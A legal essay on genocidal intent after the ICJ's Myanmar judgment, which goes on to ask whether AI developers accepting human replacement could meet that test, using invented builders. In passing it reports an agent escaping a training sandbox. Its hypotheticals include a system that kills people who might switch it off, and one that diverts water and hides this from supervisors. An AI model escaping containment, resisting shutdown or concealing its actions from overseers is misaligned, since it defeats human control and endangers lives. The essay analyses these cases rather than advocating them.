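Milanovic concludes that the ICJ interpreted genocidal intent as it had before, apart from "a bit of interpretative loosening". Most of its discussion of the definition restates what it and the criminal tribunals had already held, so the court did not make the fresh start that Deen-Racsmány had urged in February. The judges disagreed partly about what genocidal intent is, especially when the defendant is a state. The one clear break with earlier case law that Milanovic finds concerns the duty to prevent genocide.

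This does little to support the knowledge reading. Both parties had accepted the purpose reading, so the judgment is not a considered rejection of Greenawalt's or Vest's arguments. But anyone who wants the ICJ to adopt the knowledge reading now has to argue against three judgments instead of two.

Foresight is more likely to count towards general intent than towards the intent to destroy a group. While the case was still pending, Just Security's *Elements of Genocide* urged the judges to accept *dolus eventualis* for the intent to kill, and Haque (2026) returned to the general mental element in *General Intent in Gambia v. Myanmar*. A court that accepts this proposal must still decide whether anyone meant to destroy the group.

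### The evidence of intent

The judges considered four groups of factors that might support an inference of genocidal intent:

- the general context, which included discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement;
- the selective targeting of Rohingya villages and people, and the organised resettlement of other communities in areas where the army had burned and razed villages;
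- sexual violence and the targeting of children, which the judges classed as acts that "violate the foundations" of the group;
- the systematic nature and scale of the conduct.

The first is the most noticeable departure from the Croatian case, in which the judges declined to debate the war's "political and historical origins". *Kontext Als Absicht* ("Context as Intention") (Theilen, 2026) cites that refusal to show how the court's emphasis has shifted. This time the judges spent 35 paragraphs on how Myanmar had treated the Rohingya over the years, from citizenship and marriage rules to a network of military accounts on Facebook. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports their finding that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts.

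Theilen also sees a place for context in the list of prohibited acts. Soldiers kill and wound particular people, but a whole system of restrictions can create destructive "conditions of life". Many critics complain that the law of genocide separates violence from its history. Theilen doesn't think the judgment answers them, but does think the court has become more alert to the problem.

Mohan would go further and locate the intent in the context itself. The ICJ used the context only as evidence of intent, so hostile laws and propaganda would not be enough if the judges believed that nobody in the army wanted to destroy the Rohingya.

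The context is ambiguous evidence of intent to destroy. A government that has told a people for decades that they are foreigners may want to destroy them, or it may want them to leave. In September 2017 the army's commander, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job". This is evidence of a long-standing aim, but calling the Rohingya "Bengali" implied that they belonged in Bangladesh, so the aim might have been to send them there.

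The resettlement of other communities has the same weakness as evidence. It suggests that whoever planned it wanted the Rohingya gone for good, which rules out a brief counter-terrorist operation that got out of control. It does not show whether the planners wanted to kill them or to drive them across the border.

The third group is stronger evidence of intent. Soldiers can use rape and murder to frighten a population into leaving, as the ICJ found Serb forces had done in Croatia. But children are not fighters, and an army that already has them in its power does not need to kill them to move them. The judges did not find conclusive proof that Myanmar imposed measures to prevent births, but they still treated sexual violence as relevant to intent. These findings are consistent, because an act can show what someone wants without falling under every heading in Article II.

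The attacks on people in flight may be the best evidence of genocidal intent. If the army wanted only to empty the villages, those people were already doing what it wanted. One such shooting might be the work of a cruel or frightened soldier, but if units in different places fire on people who are leaving, expulsion becomes a less convincing explanation. Philosophers use a similar test to tell a means from a side effect, asking whether a killer goes after those who escape.

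### Genocide beside other aims

Most importantly, the court clarified the "only reasonable inference" test, confirming that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. Milanovic agrees and finds it "frankly astonishing" how much confusion there had been about this.

A government therefore can't defeat the charge just by proving that it had a military or territorial goal. It needs a reasonable explanation of the evidence in which it pursued that goal without the intent to destroy.

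Before the judgment, Myanmar had already accepted that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims, but maintained that The Gambia had to prove that it did (Just Security). *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) reports that the judges all agreed on the distinction too. The clarification will probably matter more in future cases, where governments might otherwise have argued that any genuine war aim was a complete defence.

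The judgment did not make a foreseen result count as an aim. Suppose a general wants an empty strip of land along a border and drives its people into the mountains in January. He knows that most of them will freeze, but he would not object if an aid agency met them with tents and blankets. His only aim is the empty border, though he foresees the deaths. A second general, who also sends troops ahead to burn the shelters on the pass so that nobody will live to come back, aims at both the empty border and the deaths.

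Under the judgment, the second general's wish for a secure border does not rule out genocidal intent, because he also intends to destroy the group. The first general's legal position has not changed. He knows the group will be destroyed, and would be guilty of genocide if knowledge were enough, but the rule about coexisting intents applies only when one of them is to destroy the group.

### The dissent

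Six judges did not accept that The Gambia had met the test. They thought forced displacement and collective punishment could still reasonably explain what the army did. According to Milanovic, the joint dissent accuses the majority of formally keeping the court's earlier case law while undermining it through their treatment of the facts.

Klamberg argues that courts need a method for assessing explanations like these. Judges should ask whether the evidence supports the explanation and whether the explanation excludes genocidal intent.

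Displacement easily passes the first part, since more than 700,000 people fled and the majority listed forcible displacement among its factors. The judges had room to disagree about the second part. Displacement excludes genocidal intent only if the army wanted the Rohingya to leave and did not also want to destroy a substantial part of them. The razed villages and the resettlement fit that explanation well, but the killing of captives and of people who were fleeing fits it badly.

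The operations followed ARSA's attacks, which gives some support to collective punishment too. Whether that excludes genocidal intent depends on the kind of punishment. An army that burns a village's houses in revenge may want the inhabitants to live and remember it. If it kills everyone it can catch, it is punishing them by destroying them, and revenge is only the motive. The massacres look more like the second case, though the dissenters could reply that soldiers might massacre some villages to warn the rest, without wanting to destroy the Rohingya of the region.

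The majority could consistently find that only one reasonable explanation existed, even though six of the fifteen judges thought another was reasonable. An explanation is reasonable in this sense only if the evidence supports it, and it isn't enough that an intelligent person might believe it. Each judge has to decide whether the evidence does support it, and some of them may be wrong. Criminal courts often convict by majority without treating a single dissent as proof of reasonable doubt. Still, a close vote is a sign that the evidence was less one-sided than "fully conclusive" suggests.

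### A more flexible court

Milanovic thinks the dissenters' complaint is partly valid as a description. In his view, the majority kept a high standard of proof and a strict test, but its overall assessment of the evidence was "substantially more flexible" than in the past. He sees many reasons for and against this flexibility, and thinks every judge's answer to whether it was justified depends partly on prior, even ideological, commitments. He calls the majority's approach legitimate on the whole, but does not say he would have decided the case the same way.

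Cohen and Shany are more worried about blurring the line between genocide and ethnic cleansing. Their concern is strongest where the majority relied on discrimination, burned villages and resettlement, which are all typical of ethnic cleansing, and weaker where it relied on what soldiers did to people who were captive or already leaving. If later judges treat the first kind of evidence as sufficient on its own, the distinction that decided the Croatian case will mean little.

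Although the definition has not changed, flexibility about evidence could also affect people who foresee a destruction without seeking it. The more readily judges infer purpose from conduct, the greater the risk that they will find it where there was only knowledge. A court might infer that the slaver who works one small people to death wanted to destroy them, when he wanted only their labour. It could draw that inference because he selected his victims from a single group, the deaths are systematic and large-scale, and his society may well have laws that leave the group unprotected.

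The mine director is at much less risk of conviction. He can't deny the scale of the deaths, but he didn't single out victims or attack anyone who fled, and he has no history of hostility towards the people on the river. Even a flexible court would struggle to find that he sought their destruction.

The next large test may be South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, thinks the judgment has made that case considerably stronger in law, although politics may make the judges more cautious. Milanovic points to a factual difference between the cases, since most deaths in Gaza resulted from the hostilities themselves.

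## Could builders who accept human disappearance meet the test?

The mine director destroys a people although he wants only ore. An AI developer who wants only scientific knowledge or money could in principle do the same to all of humanity, by building systems that he knows will replace it. A succession project is an effort to build AI systems whose makers want, accept or risk the replacement of humanity.

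No published legal analysis seems to address whether an AI developer could have genocidal intent. The closest is the argument that omnicide needs its own convention, but it concerns people who destroy humanity intentionally. The analysis here therefore extrapolates from cases about massacres and expulsions, and no court has tested it. It uses invented developers because the public statements of real ones don't come close to proving a crime.

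### Predictions, hopes and warnings

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent robots could carry on human culture "without us, and without the genes that built us". Human DNA, he added, would then have lost an evolutionary race. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he described the same future as humanity producing "a worthy successor", or as humanity overcoming its inherited limits and turning itself into something new. In 1995, he told *Wired* about a sphere of machine activity spreading through space towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, in a passage included in Elon University's collection of predictions.

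In *The Artilect War* (2008), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis used "artilects" for machines far more intelligent than people, and "Cosmists" for those who want to build them. He expected the dispute over artilects to cause a war that would kill billions. He was also running a project in China to build an artificial brain. He called himself "highly ambivalent", and he told Vice that it would be tragic for humanity to stop at its present level, but that going ahead risked extinction. He used to end his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe it out. Usually between 40 and 60% voted in favour.

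Richard Sutton, who developed many of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. His argument has four steps:

- nobody governs humanity as a whole;
- researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works;
- they won't stop at the human level;
- over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

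Sutton said the outcome could be good or bad, and that people should want change to be voluntary, not imposed. But he encourages them to feel positive about it. An abstract for one of his talks, in *The future of AI*, recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" if it is the next big step in the development of the universe. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that humans should not resist AI's rise.

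Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, has also written about a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining it as an entity that is more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive, and therefore has more "moral value than all of humanity". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls people with views of this kind "AI successionists".

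The views of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, are known mostly through other people's accounts. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in 2017 that he had heard Page argue with Elon Musk at a party. In Tegmark's account, Page thought digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people left digital minds free. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism. Neither Tegmark nor Teslo describes Page as wanting anyone to die.

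Musk posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace the human species. Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to people afterwards.

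The heads of the largest AI companies mostly talk about human disappearance as a danger. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that such leaders are also racing to make the technology more powerful.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2026 that he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, agree that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea". EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he thought this could happen by accident or by design. Later that month, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two men wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that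 gives up humanity's control over its future. The same post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposes that labs agree on limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be or who would check.

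### Wanting, accepting and fearing

Very few of these people say they want humanity to disappear. Faggella wants a worthy successor, and Sutton wants people to be proud of their successors. A person can want either without wanting anyone to die, just as parents can hope their children will outdo them. Moravec's "not last long" and Sutton's "inevitable" are predictions.

Acceptance is more common. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. She also talked to a man who builds AI at a large lab and expects a superintelligence to rule over humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, adding that he most feared that everyone might die. One speaker can therefore belong in two categories, since he accepts that people will lose control but fears their deaths. Teslo also says that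 most people she meets want humanity to survive.

Press coverage often blurs the difference between wanting humanity's end and accepting it. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises an essay by David A. Price about people in the industry whom Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". According to the headline, they hope for this outcome, but the article describes some of them as "pretty okay with" the possibility that AI will subjugate, replace or wipe out humanity. On the purpose reading, whether someone hopes for a people's destruction or is okay with it can decide whether they are guilty of genocide.

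If they are sincere, Altman, Brockman and the signatories of the 2023 statement fear the outcome. So does Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei postponed training the company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

### What a statement can prove

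A clear statement of purpose can be strong evidence of genocidal intent. The ICTY's appeal judges thought Jelisić's talk of ridding the world of Muslims helped to show such intent, but he was killing Muslims when he said it. A remark about the distant future by someone who has harmed nobody shows what he thinks about an idea, but not what he would be trying to do if he later released a dangerous system. Intent has to exist when the perpetrator acts, and people change their minds about AI quite often.

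Context also matters. The ICJ's view of President Tudjman's remark about the Serbs depended on the rest of his sentence. A judge would want to read what Musk was replying to before deciding what "success condition" meant, and would be even more cautious about a story in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026). In it, a European AI researcher describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host was delighted that his guests belonged to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. The words are the researcher's paraphrase, so a court would know only roughly what the host said, and nothing about how seriously he meant it.

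A court would not have to accept a denial at face value, but to reject one it would need much better evidence than an outsider's interpretation of someone's essays. Amodei, for example, has rejected the idea that he or Anthropic supports "handover", meaning that humanity would entrust its future to an AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writings and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise. This dispute would not affect a charge of genocide, because in the usual versions of handover people survive but lose control, and losing control is not destruction in the Convention's sense.

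A developer who says publicly that his product might kill everyone can't later claim that the danger never occurred to him. But his warning is also some evidence that he doesn't want it to happen, and courts should be wary of treating the most candid developers as the guiltiest. His later conduct is better evidence of what he wants. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, which fits its stated priorities better than continuing would have.

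### Six invented builders

Suppose that each of five developers runs a data centre in Iceland, where electricity is cheap. Each releases an AI system that seizes the country's power stations and cuts off the heating. Most Icelanders die before other countries manage to destroy the data centre. If they had failed, the rest of humanity would have died too. (Some people have to survive, or there would be nobody to hold a trial.)

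Icelanders are a national group, and killing them is one of the listed acts. Assume also that the law treats the system's killings as the developer's own. That would be a difficult question in a real trial, especially if the system had made decisions that its maker didn't foresee. The developers differ in what they had in mind:

- The misanthrope thinks the planet would be better off without people, and designed his system to kill them all.
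- The expansionist wants to cover the planet with computers. People use land and power that she needs, and might switch her machines off, so her system gets rid of them.
- The replacer thinks machines should have humanity's place. He bears people no ill will and doesn't need their land.
- The mourner is working on a scientific problem that only such a system can solve. She is certain that it will kill everyone, and is very sorry about it.
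- The gambler thinks there is a 10% chance that his system will kill everyone and a 90% chance that it will cure most diseases.

The matchmaker, a sixth developer, sells AI companions so charming that people stop looking for partners. He expects births to fall until nobody is left, and doesn't mind. His system kills nobody, but Icelanders have almost stopped having children. We can test his state of mind by assuming for now that a court counts this as one of the listed acts.

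The table shows which of them would have an intent to destroy the Icelanders, leaving aside the words "as such". The last column applies Triffterer's view that *dolus eventualis* is enough.

| Builder | Purpose reading | Greenawalt's standard | *Dolus eventualis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misanthrope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expansionist | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Replacer | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably |
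| Mourner | No | No | Yes |
| Gambler | No | No | Doubtful |
| Matchmaker | No | No | Probably not |

Greenawalt's standard gives the same results here as the purpose reading, even though it treats knowledge as enough. Purpose remains one ground for guilt, so the standard covers the misanthrope, and the expansionist and replacer insofar as they have a purpose. The other ground, knowledge, requires a campaign that targets members of a protected group. This excludes the mourner, who knows as well as anyone can that the Icelanders will die, because nobody has targeted the Icelanders.

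*Dolus eventualis* easily covers a builder who mourns the end of humanity but goes ahead, certain that her project will cause it. Her regret makes no difference, because a person can accept a result that makes her miserable.

### The expansionist and the replacer

The expansionist resembles the militia leader who kills a people to mine the ore beneath their villages. The deaths are her means of getting land and keeping her machines running. Her best defence is that she needed people to leave, not to die. If she had offered the Icelanders ships and somewhere to go, a court might treat her like a government that expels a population. But she wants the whole planet, so there is nowhere to send them, and she can hardly call their deaths a side effect.

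The defence is stronger if she needed only part of the planet, or needed people only to be powerless. Her system might then have locked people out of the control rooms without cutting off what they needed to live. A court would look at whether she had considered such a design and why she had rejected it. If she rejected it only because killing everyone cost less, she still chose killing as her means.

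The replacer is harder to classify, because replacing humanity can mean several things. Machines might take over the decisions and leave people to live comfortably, as in a handover. People might gradually turn themselves into machines, as Moravec and Sutton suggest they could. Or machines might exist instead of people, which is the only one of these outcomes that clearly requires people to be gone.

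If the replacer would consider his project a success even if the Icelanders lived happily beside his machines forever, then he at most foresaw their deaths.

Even if the replacer wanted the Icelanders gone, he might have expected to wait for them to die of old age. He would then have aimed at a world without them, but not at killing them. If his system cut off the heating because of a design mistake, their deaths brought about the result he wanted in a way he did not intend. If he designed the system to speed up their disappearance, he is in the same position as the misanthrope. The table therefore lists the result as doubtful, because "replacement" could describe either plan.

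A builder who sets out to replace humanity is probably guilty under *dolus eventualis*, because most people who did so would realise that the transition might be deadly. He would not meet that standard if he honestly expected the transition to be peaceful.

### A 10% risk

The gambler's figure is not outlandish. Teslo reports that people in San Francisco constantly discuss the probability of human extinction and that many put it at 10% or higher. These are mostly estimates of the risk from AI development as a whole, whereas the gambler is taking the entire risk with one release.

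A builder who sees a 10% chance that his project will kill everyone lacks both purpose and knowledge, because he thinks that everyone will probably live. With about 8.3 billion people on Earth, that risk amounts to 830 million deaths on average. But the law's categories do not depend on how much is at stake, so an activist who blows up a factory knowing that the night guard will die has knowledge and the builder does not.

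*Dolus eventualis* covers people who take risks, but they must accept the possible result as well as know about the risk. If a man points a revolver with ten chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger for a bet, most people would say he had accepted the stranger's death. A builder who gambles with human extinction looks much the same, but endangers everyone on Earth.

The gambler has some answers that the man with the revolver lacks. He may have spent years on safeguards and believe that they will hold. He may also think that a more careless rival would otherwise build the same system within months. This second belief is a reason for acting, so it does not show that he rejected the result, though it might reduce his blame if it is true. Under an old test in German legal scholarship, what matters is whether the person would still have acted if he had known for certain that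 the harm would occur. The gambler would not have, so on that test he trusted to luck, and his state of mind was closer to recklessness than to *dolus eventualis*.

He would also have died himself. A similar fact mattered in a German case. In 2016, two men raced their cars through the centre of Berlin and killed another driver. The Federal Court of Justice overturned their murder convictions in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered that the men were endangering their own lives. People whose own lives are at risk often believe that the crash won't happen. After a retrial, however, the same court upheld a murder conviction for the driver who hit the victim's car.

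These considerations conflict, and the result would depend on the evidence. A court could infer that the gambler had reconciled himself to the end of humanity if his emails show him cancelling tests that might have forced him to stop, but probably not if they show that he twice delayed the release to fix a fault.

### The matchmaker

The table includes the matchmaker only on the generous assumption that his conduct falls under the Convention. The Convention covers "imposing measures intended to prevent births", but he imposes nothing. His customers buy his companions because they like them. It would be strange to call an adult who freely chooses not to have children a victim of genocide, even if every other Icelander makes the same choice.

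If a court ignored this problem, he would seem to have *dolus eventualis*, since he foresees that the Icelanders will come to an end and accepts it. But if all the members of a people live out their lives and choose to have no children, it is doubtful that anyone has destroyed that people. The same doubt applies to the dinner host's guests if they upload their minds voluntarily and raise no families.

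The result would be different if the matchmaker secretly put a contraceptive in the water supply. He would then be imposing a measure intended to prevent births. If he did it so that no Icelanders would be left, even the purpose reading would cover him. If he only wanted couples to have more time for his products, a court would again have to decide whether the end of the group was his aim or a side effect.

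### What "as such" does to the table

The misanthrope's row is less secure than it looks. He kills Icelanders because they are human and his data centre is in their country, not because of their nationality. The ICTR's interpretation requires group membership to be one reason for choosing the victims, so under it he could be guilty of mass murder but not genocide. If "as such" meant only that the target is in fact a national group, he would probably be convicted of genocide, because killing everyone on Earth would destroy the Icelandic nation.

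The expansionist and the replacer have the same defence, but some changes to the facts would remove it. Suppose Icelandic law allows any citizen to demand that a data centre shut down. To prevent this, the expansionist sends drones to attack Icelanders living in Canada, but not their Canadian neighbours. She still wants only land and power, but she now chooses her victims because they are Icelanders, and her commercial motive does not excuse her.

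The misanthrope would also be easier to convict if he made an exception, for example if he were Danish and designed his system to spare Danes. After the Stakić appeal, prosecutors couldn't define his target as "non-Danes" and would have to prove his intent towards the Icelanders separately. But because his system would check people's nationality before killing them, he would find it much harder to argue that nationality played no part.

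The words "as such" could undo every positive result in the *dolus eventualis* column. The mourner accepts the destruction of the Icelanders, but she does not choose them for being Icelandic. To convict her, a court would have to lower the mental standard and also hold that "as such" does little more than identify the kinds of group the Convention protects. Berster's view that those words imply a goal would rule out the mourner's conviction even more firmly.

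So if courts keep the ICTR's interpretation, none of the six builders clearly has genocidal intent, including the misanthrope, who set out to kill everybody. A court trying the misanthrope would have a strong incentive to avoid this odd result. It could say that the ICTR's judges were distinguishing genocide from ordinary mass murder and were not thinking of a crime that ends every nation at once. That argument is reasonable, but it extends a criminal definition to a case nobody had in mind, and strict construction counts against doing so.

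The same uncertainty affects the builders' staff. An engineer who knows that the misanthrope wants everyone dead can be guilty of aiding genocide only if the misanthrope's act counts as genocide. The mourner's engineer could not be guilty of aiding genocide on the purpose reading, because nobody in her laboratory seeks to destroy anyone.

### A state's project

Suppose a government builds the system itself and puts its national AI project in a dry northern province, home to an ethnic minority of 200,000. Cooling the machines uses most of the river's water, and over two years 60,000 members of the minority die of thirst and disease. Another state sues at the ICJ. The documents in the case include a speech in which the science minister calls humanity "a stage to be completed".

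The government denies that it intended to destroy anyone and says it wanted profit, scientific discoveries and a military advantage over its neighbour. These aims would be credible, because people already give such reasons for building advanced AI. De Garis expected the artificial-brain industry to have enormous economic momentum and even greater military momentum, since neither of two rival defence ministries could risk falling behind. OpenAI likewise describes a growing national stake in having the most capable systems.

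Under the "only reasonable inference" test, the judges have to ask whether each of the government's aims explains what happened to the minority without an intent to destroy it, so the government doesn't win just by proving that it had those aims.

Profit explains why the project used the nearest river instead of building a pipeline, but not why officials turned down a foreign company's offer to build one for free. Science explains why researchers wanted a larger machine, but not why the police stopped families from leaving the province. Military advantage is the hardest motive to rule out. It explains the haste and the secrecy, and it may also explain the roadblocks, if the government feared that refugees would describe the site to foreign journalists.

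If this is all the evidence, the judges probably can't find genocidal intent. The government may have wanted the machines so badly that it did not care who died. That explanation is appalling but reasonable, and it leaves the minority's destruction as a side effect. A knowledge standard would make the same facts much more dangerous for the government, because its three aims would no longer be rival explanations and the judges could concentrate on what officials knew about the deaths. Under Greenawalt's version of that standard, the minority would still have to be the target of a campaign.

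Suppose investigators then find that soldiers filled in the villages' wells, which were too salty to cool the machines. Neither profit nor science explains that, and it is hard to see what military use it had. If the project's planners also rejected two cheaper sites because nobody from the minority lived there, the only reasonable explanation may be that the government wanted both the machines and the destruction of the minority, and it wouldn't matter which it wanted more.

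The minister's speech would be weak evidence of genocidal intent. In the Myanmar case, hostile laws and propaganda supported an inference of intent because they concerned the Rohingya. The minister described all of humanity as obsolete and did not single out this minority. The speech shows an unusual indifference to human survival, which if anything supports the government's claim that it did not care who lived near the site. A speech calling the minority a waste of water would be much stronger evidence of intent.

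A government might also blame the machines. Suppose the system diverted the water on its own initiative and hid this from the officials who were supposed to supervise it. The ICJ looks for intent in the people whose conduct counts as the state's, so the system's goals would not be the state's intent. If no official wanted the minority destroyed, there may have been no genocide.

The state's duty to prevent genocide would not fill this gap, because a state breaks that duty only if someone commits genocide, and the Convention refers to "persons" committing it. The state's neighbour might still have a claim under other treaties, such as those on human rights or shared rivers. The duty to prevent would matter more if the project belonged to a private developer like the misanthrope and his government had reason to know what he was planning.

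### Extermination

The misanthrope cannot defend himself against a charge of extermination by showing that he killed all nations alike. Extermination is a crime against humanity that covers the mass killing of any civilians, including by depriving them of food or medicine. The prosecution does not have to prove an intent to destroy a group. At the ICC, the ordinary rule in Article 30 applies, so it is enough that the killer knows the deaths will follow. He must also know that his conduct is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, or intend it to be.

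The mourner is certain that her system will kill everyone, so she has the first of these. But the definition also requires an attack "directed against" a civilian population, carried out to further a state's or an organisation's policy to commit such an attack. The ICTY interpreted "directed against" to mean that civilians must be the primary object of the attack. The mourner can say that she directed her efforts at a scientific problem, as the mine director can say that he directed his at ore. Extermination is therefore a less reliable alternative to genocide in these cases than its mental element suggests.

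A court could reply that someone who knowingly cuts off a whole country's heating in winter is attacking its people, whatever she hopes to learn from it. That seems the better view when the deaths are certain and she has chosen to cause them, but it stretches the phrase "directed against", which ordinarily describes what a person is aiming at.

The gambler would probably be acquitted of extermination at the ICC on the mental element alone, because he is aware only that deaths may occur. The Cambodian war crimes court also required an intent to kill on a large scale for extermination, although it accepted *dolus eventualis* for murder. Prosecutors might have more success in national courts. The Model Penal Code, for example, treats a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to the value of human life, and a prosecutor could make that case against someone who took a one-in-ten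 risk of killing everyone.

### Ecocide

The proposed international crime of ecocide would come closer to covering the gambler. In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation drafted a definition for the Rome Statute: unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of "a substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding the crime to the Statute in 2024.

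The proposal does not require anyone to seek the damage, or even to be sure that it will happen. The identity of the victims doesn't matter either, so nobody would have to argue about "as such". If the mourner's machines were going to strip the land and boil the lakes, her certainty would be more than enough. The gambler could argue that 10% is not a "substantial" likelihood. The definition gives no figure, but a court might well consider one chance in ten substantial when the damage would be irreversible.

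Prosecutors would also have to show that the act was unlawful or wanton. The panel defined "wanton" as reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. This resembles double effect's test of proportion, which the purpose reading of genocide leaves out. The gambler would point to the diseases he hoped to cure. A court would be very unlikely to decide that those cures justified a 10% chance of killing everyone, but it would at least consider whether the risk was worth taking, which no reading of genocidal intent requires.

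The proposal is limited too, because it covers only damage to the environment. The panel counted grave effects on human life only as one way in which that damage can be severe. A developer whose system killed everyone with a virus but left the forests standing might therefore not have committed ecocide, unless judges treated people as part of the biosphere.
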